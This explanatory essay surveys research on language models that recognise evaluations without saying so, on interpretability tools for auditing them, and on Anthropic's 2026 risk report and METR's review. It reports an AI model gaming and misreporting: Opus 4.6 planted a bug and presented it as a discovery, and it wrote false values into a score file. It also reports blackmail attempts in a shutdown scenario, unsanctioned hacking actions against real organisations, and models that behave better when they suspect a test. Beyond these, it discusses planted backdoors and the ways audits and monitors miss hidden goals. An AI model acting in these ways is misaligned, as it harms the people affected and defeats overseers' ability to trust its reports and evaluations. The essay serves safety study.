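Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure how often it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model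 recognised fewer tests.

### How a recognised test misleads

Suppose a model treats a share $a$ of its test runs as staged. If it misbehaves at rate $b_{\text{staged}}$ in those runs and at rate $b_{\text{real}}$ in the others, the test measures

$$r = a\,b_{\text{staged}} + (1-a)\,b_{\text{real}}.$$

In real use $a$ should be close to zero, so the developer needs to know $b_{\text{real}}$. If the model treats 95% of test runs as staged and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 7% of the runs it takes to be real, then $r$ is 0.35%. A test with 180 runs would then have a 53% chance of finding no misbehaviour. More runs would turn up a few cases, but the measured rate would still be about one-twentieth of $b_{\text{real}}$. A test can also overstate the rate, if a model misbehaves because it treats the scenario as a game.

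In a 2026 incident, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. The scores can't settle the disagreement, since either explanation would lead to the same good results.

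### Ablating "fake" and "fictional"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, returned "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

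The researchers then collected 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation", "mock" and "testing". They removed the corresponding directions from the residual stream at every token position, in the layers where the lens gives sensible readouts. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
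| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the runs are independent, zero cases in 180 means the normal rate is probably below 1.7%, so the 13 blackmail attempts (7%) in the ablated runs are unlikely to be chance. The model's good behaviour had depended partly on those directions, but the model still declined in the large majority of ablated runs, where it reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

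It is harder to say that the ablation removed only test awareness. The list also includes "sham", "hypoth" and the fragment "fals", which a model might need in order to doubt a forged email or think through the consequences of a threat. Related concepts can suffer too, because there are more J-lens directions than dimensions and the directions therefore overlap. Suppose that a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with each of 28 directions that are perpendicular to one another. Projecting out all 28 removes

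$$28 \times 0.15^2 = 0.63$$

of the concept's strength along its own direction, although no single overlap looks important. The real loss would probably be smaller, since directions such as "fake" and "faker" largely duplicate each other. Removing 28 unrelated word directions, chosen to have similar strength, would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption.

A model that has lost part of its ability to represent a situation as fake also differs from a model that has good reason to think the situation is real. The 7% comes from the model with the lost ability. It is evidence that a tendency to blackmail can appear when these directions are missing, but not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive.

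### Turning an activation into text and back

Where the J-lens returns a list of single words, a natural language autoencoder returns several short passages of text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only that explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

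$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2,$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. Training both copies on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method's main advantage over a probe is that it needs no labels for what an activation means. But the verbalizer learned partly from Opus 4.5's guesses, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

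The training objective does not reward explanations for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices carry the information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well on the altered texts, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

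The explanations still contain many false statements. For example, the verbalizer's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

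An inspector can catch an invented quotation by looking at the original text, but has no such check for a statement about what the model intends. The verbalizer is a language model and might infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain.

### Inside the Opus 4.6 audit

For this reason, the researchers treated the explanations as hypotheses and looked for other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one transcript, explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue for Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne." Across five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers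 suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports the explanations, because false ones would have been unlikely to lead the researchers to real errors in the data.

In another case, the researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this, showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

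The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. When Gurnee's team applied the J-lens to a very similar case from the audit, the word "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. The system prompt had described the tool's outputs as hidden from users, which explains the word without a plan to deceive them, though an inspector could easily mistake it for evidence of one.

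Other readouts matched behavior that was already suspicious. After failing to find a bug in a codebase, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add". In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. A reviewer could have found both problems by reading the transcripts. The readouts mainly help in judging intent, since they are evidence against an honest mistake.

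The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to describe a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the residual stream. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have made that word more likely.

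A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without adding anything about odd numbers. The resulting push made odd answers much more common, and a random push of the same kind had a smaller effect. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service, so this is good evidence about one fragile case.

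### Counting unspoken suspicion

The audit's most important use of the new tool was to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail anyone and its reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the tool's explanations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

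To measure this more widely, the team generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from every response and had another model decide whether any of the explanations referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript if at least one did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, 26% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

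These percentages depend heavily on the rule of one in 50. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations at random, the chance of counting an innocent transcript would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%.$$

The low rate in real conversations shows that the grader does much better than that. By the same calculation, if a real signal appears in only 1% of the tokens, the method would miss it about 60% of the time. Something like this happened on the blackmail test, where Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the explanations revealed it. Even explanations of tokens right next to such a statement could fail to mention a test.

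Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct record of what the model represented, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. Pushing the activations towards a general direction for "being tested" raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. Together with the low rate in real use, these results are fairly good evidence that the measure rises and falls with awareness. They do not claim that a rate of 26% means the model was aware of the test in 26% of cases.

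Awareness of a benchmark may also be less worrying than it sounds. Some explanations named SWE-bench, but a model could recognise the format from its training data and still solve the problem as it would for a customer.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply the missing record of when a model believes it is being evaluated. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning while still putting the sign in its answers. An inspector who knows what the sign means can see which prompts the model recognised as evaluations, and can check whether a tool detects that recognition from the activations alone.

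Ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles (copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation) all failed to predict the sign reliably, and they did not consistently beat chance. The test was in some respects easy, because the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of an exam question.

The result is a strong reason not to treat a blank readout as proof that a model has not noticed a test. But the sign's frequency under two system prompts shows that it is an imperfect record. Both prompts told the model that it belonged to the invented family, and the second added that the interaction was an evaluation.

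| Prompts | Sign appears | Sign appears when told of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the scenarios in the last row, the model almost never produced the sign, even after the researchers had told it that it was being evaluated. The original Qwen model had mentioned that it was probably being evaluated in 13.5% of those scenarios. So a missing sign there does not show that the model failed to recognise the test, and a tool that indicated awareness might look wrong when it was right. These scenarios are also the most similar to those where Gurnee's team found that test awareness affected Claude's behaviour.

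The tools may also have been at a disadvantage because Donnelly and colleagues fitted them on the original Qwen model and then applied them to the modified one. They did this so that the tools could not learn what the sign meant. When Ni and Zou refitted a J-lens on the version of Gemma they were studying, its reading more than doubled. An auditor could refit a lens without knowing anything about the sign, and it would be useful to know how much refitting helps.

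### Searching without knowing what to look for

Anthropic's researchers knew which scenarios worried them before they applied the J-lens. An audit also has to find problems that nobody has thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could do this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor had to find the motive behind this behavior. With the autoencoder, and without access to the model's training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

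That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The team also chose the layer with the benefit of hindsight, using one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had already located the relevant concept. The output of autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model included individual habits but not the motive. The team had used that later depth for its main quantitative tests on Claude models.

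The J-lens also detected this kind of motive in a model trained to have it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the model's top 25 words even when someone asked for a sum or a banana bread recipe, and neither appeared in a normal model. But the researchers knew the motive and counted those two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have found them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

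The same difficulty arises with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each altered model with the original. One method takes the difference between the two models' weights, extracts its main directions at every layer, and uses a lens to translate them into words. With a refined J-lens called the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary J-lens usually improved the word's rank within a layer but rarely in the list combined across layers, because the same irrelevant words also rose in many layers.

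Comparing activations or outputs also worked on the unmodified backdoors, but it failed when training had made the altered model behave like the original on ordinary prompts. Other changes hid the backdoor from comparing weights but not from the other methods. No single method worked against both kinds of change, so an attacker can plan around an auditor who uses only one.

Even the result of 11 out of 12 came from a task easier than detection, because the researchers already knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent discoveries also appeared in the controls, so they were traces of the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. An auditor who could compare only with the original model would have reported both as evidence of a backdoor.

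### What METR's review rested on

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, brings together the company's evidence about misalignment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the last of these with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

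Internal evidence would most naturally be part of the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for that claim. No heading in the misalignment section mentions interpretability. In its earlier sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" among at least six reasons to think that the model could not have undermined its own assessment. Neither document's case appears to be based mainly on internal evidence. The August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

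METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

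The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. They did not run their own lens or probe on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had been milder about the Opus 4.6 report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally clearly represented, with room for more analysis.

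METR's agreement therefore does not endorse declaring a model safe by reading its internals. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for the verdict as models become more capable. To reach the same verdict about a much more capable model, Anthropic will need better evidence about what the model is disposed to do, and internal evidence is one of the few kinds that might serve.

### Whether a release should depend on it

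How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. Let $p$ be the prior probability that a model has a hidden harmful goal, $d$ the chance that the audit detects such a goal, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability of a problem is 5%, the false alarm rate is 1%, and the detection rate is 13%, similar to the auditor's success with the autoencoder. A clean result lowers the probability only to 4.4%, while an alarm raises it to about 41%. The prior and the false alarm rate are invented, and a human team with many tools might do far better than that auditor. But with a tool this insensitive, an alarm can justify delaying a release, while a clean result is little reason to go ahead.

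Repeating the audit helps if the failures are independent. Ten attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would find the goal at least once about 75% of the time, though they would also raise more false alarms. But if the autoencoder reads a layer where the motive does not appear, repeated attempts are likely to miss it for the same reason.

The case for using internal evidence is strongest when it leads to something people can check another way. In the case of the Russian answers, it pointed to faulty training data, which a developer can remove even if some of the explanations were inaccurate. The blackmail experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a perfect score. A release decision that leaves out such evidence ignores some of the best available warnings that behavioural tests overstate a model's safety.

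Anthropic recommends reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a compatible position in December 2025, when it announced a "pragmatic" approach. The team would work on concrete safety problems and judge its methods by measurable progress on them, rather than aiming mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks. Under that standard, a lens must beat simpler methods at a task with a verifiable result, but it need not reveal everything a model represents.

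Limited compute restricts how much of a model's behaviour an audit can cover. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Transcripts in production audits are often longer than that, so auditors have to choose which passages it reads. Probes and lenses need little enough compute to run on every token and could pick out passages for the autoencoder, but a passage that neither of them flags would probably go unread.

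Requiring clean readouts before release could also make them less useful. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the autoencoders, warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking explanations would teach it to satisfy the reader. Developers could do this unintentionally by retraining a model after each worrying readout until the readouts look clean.
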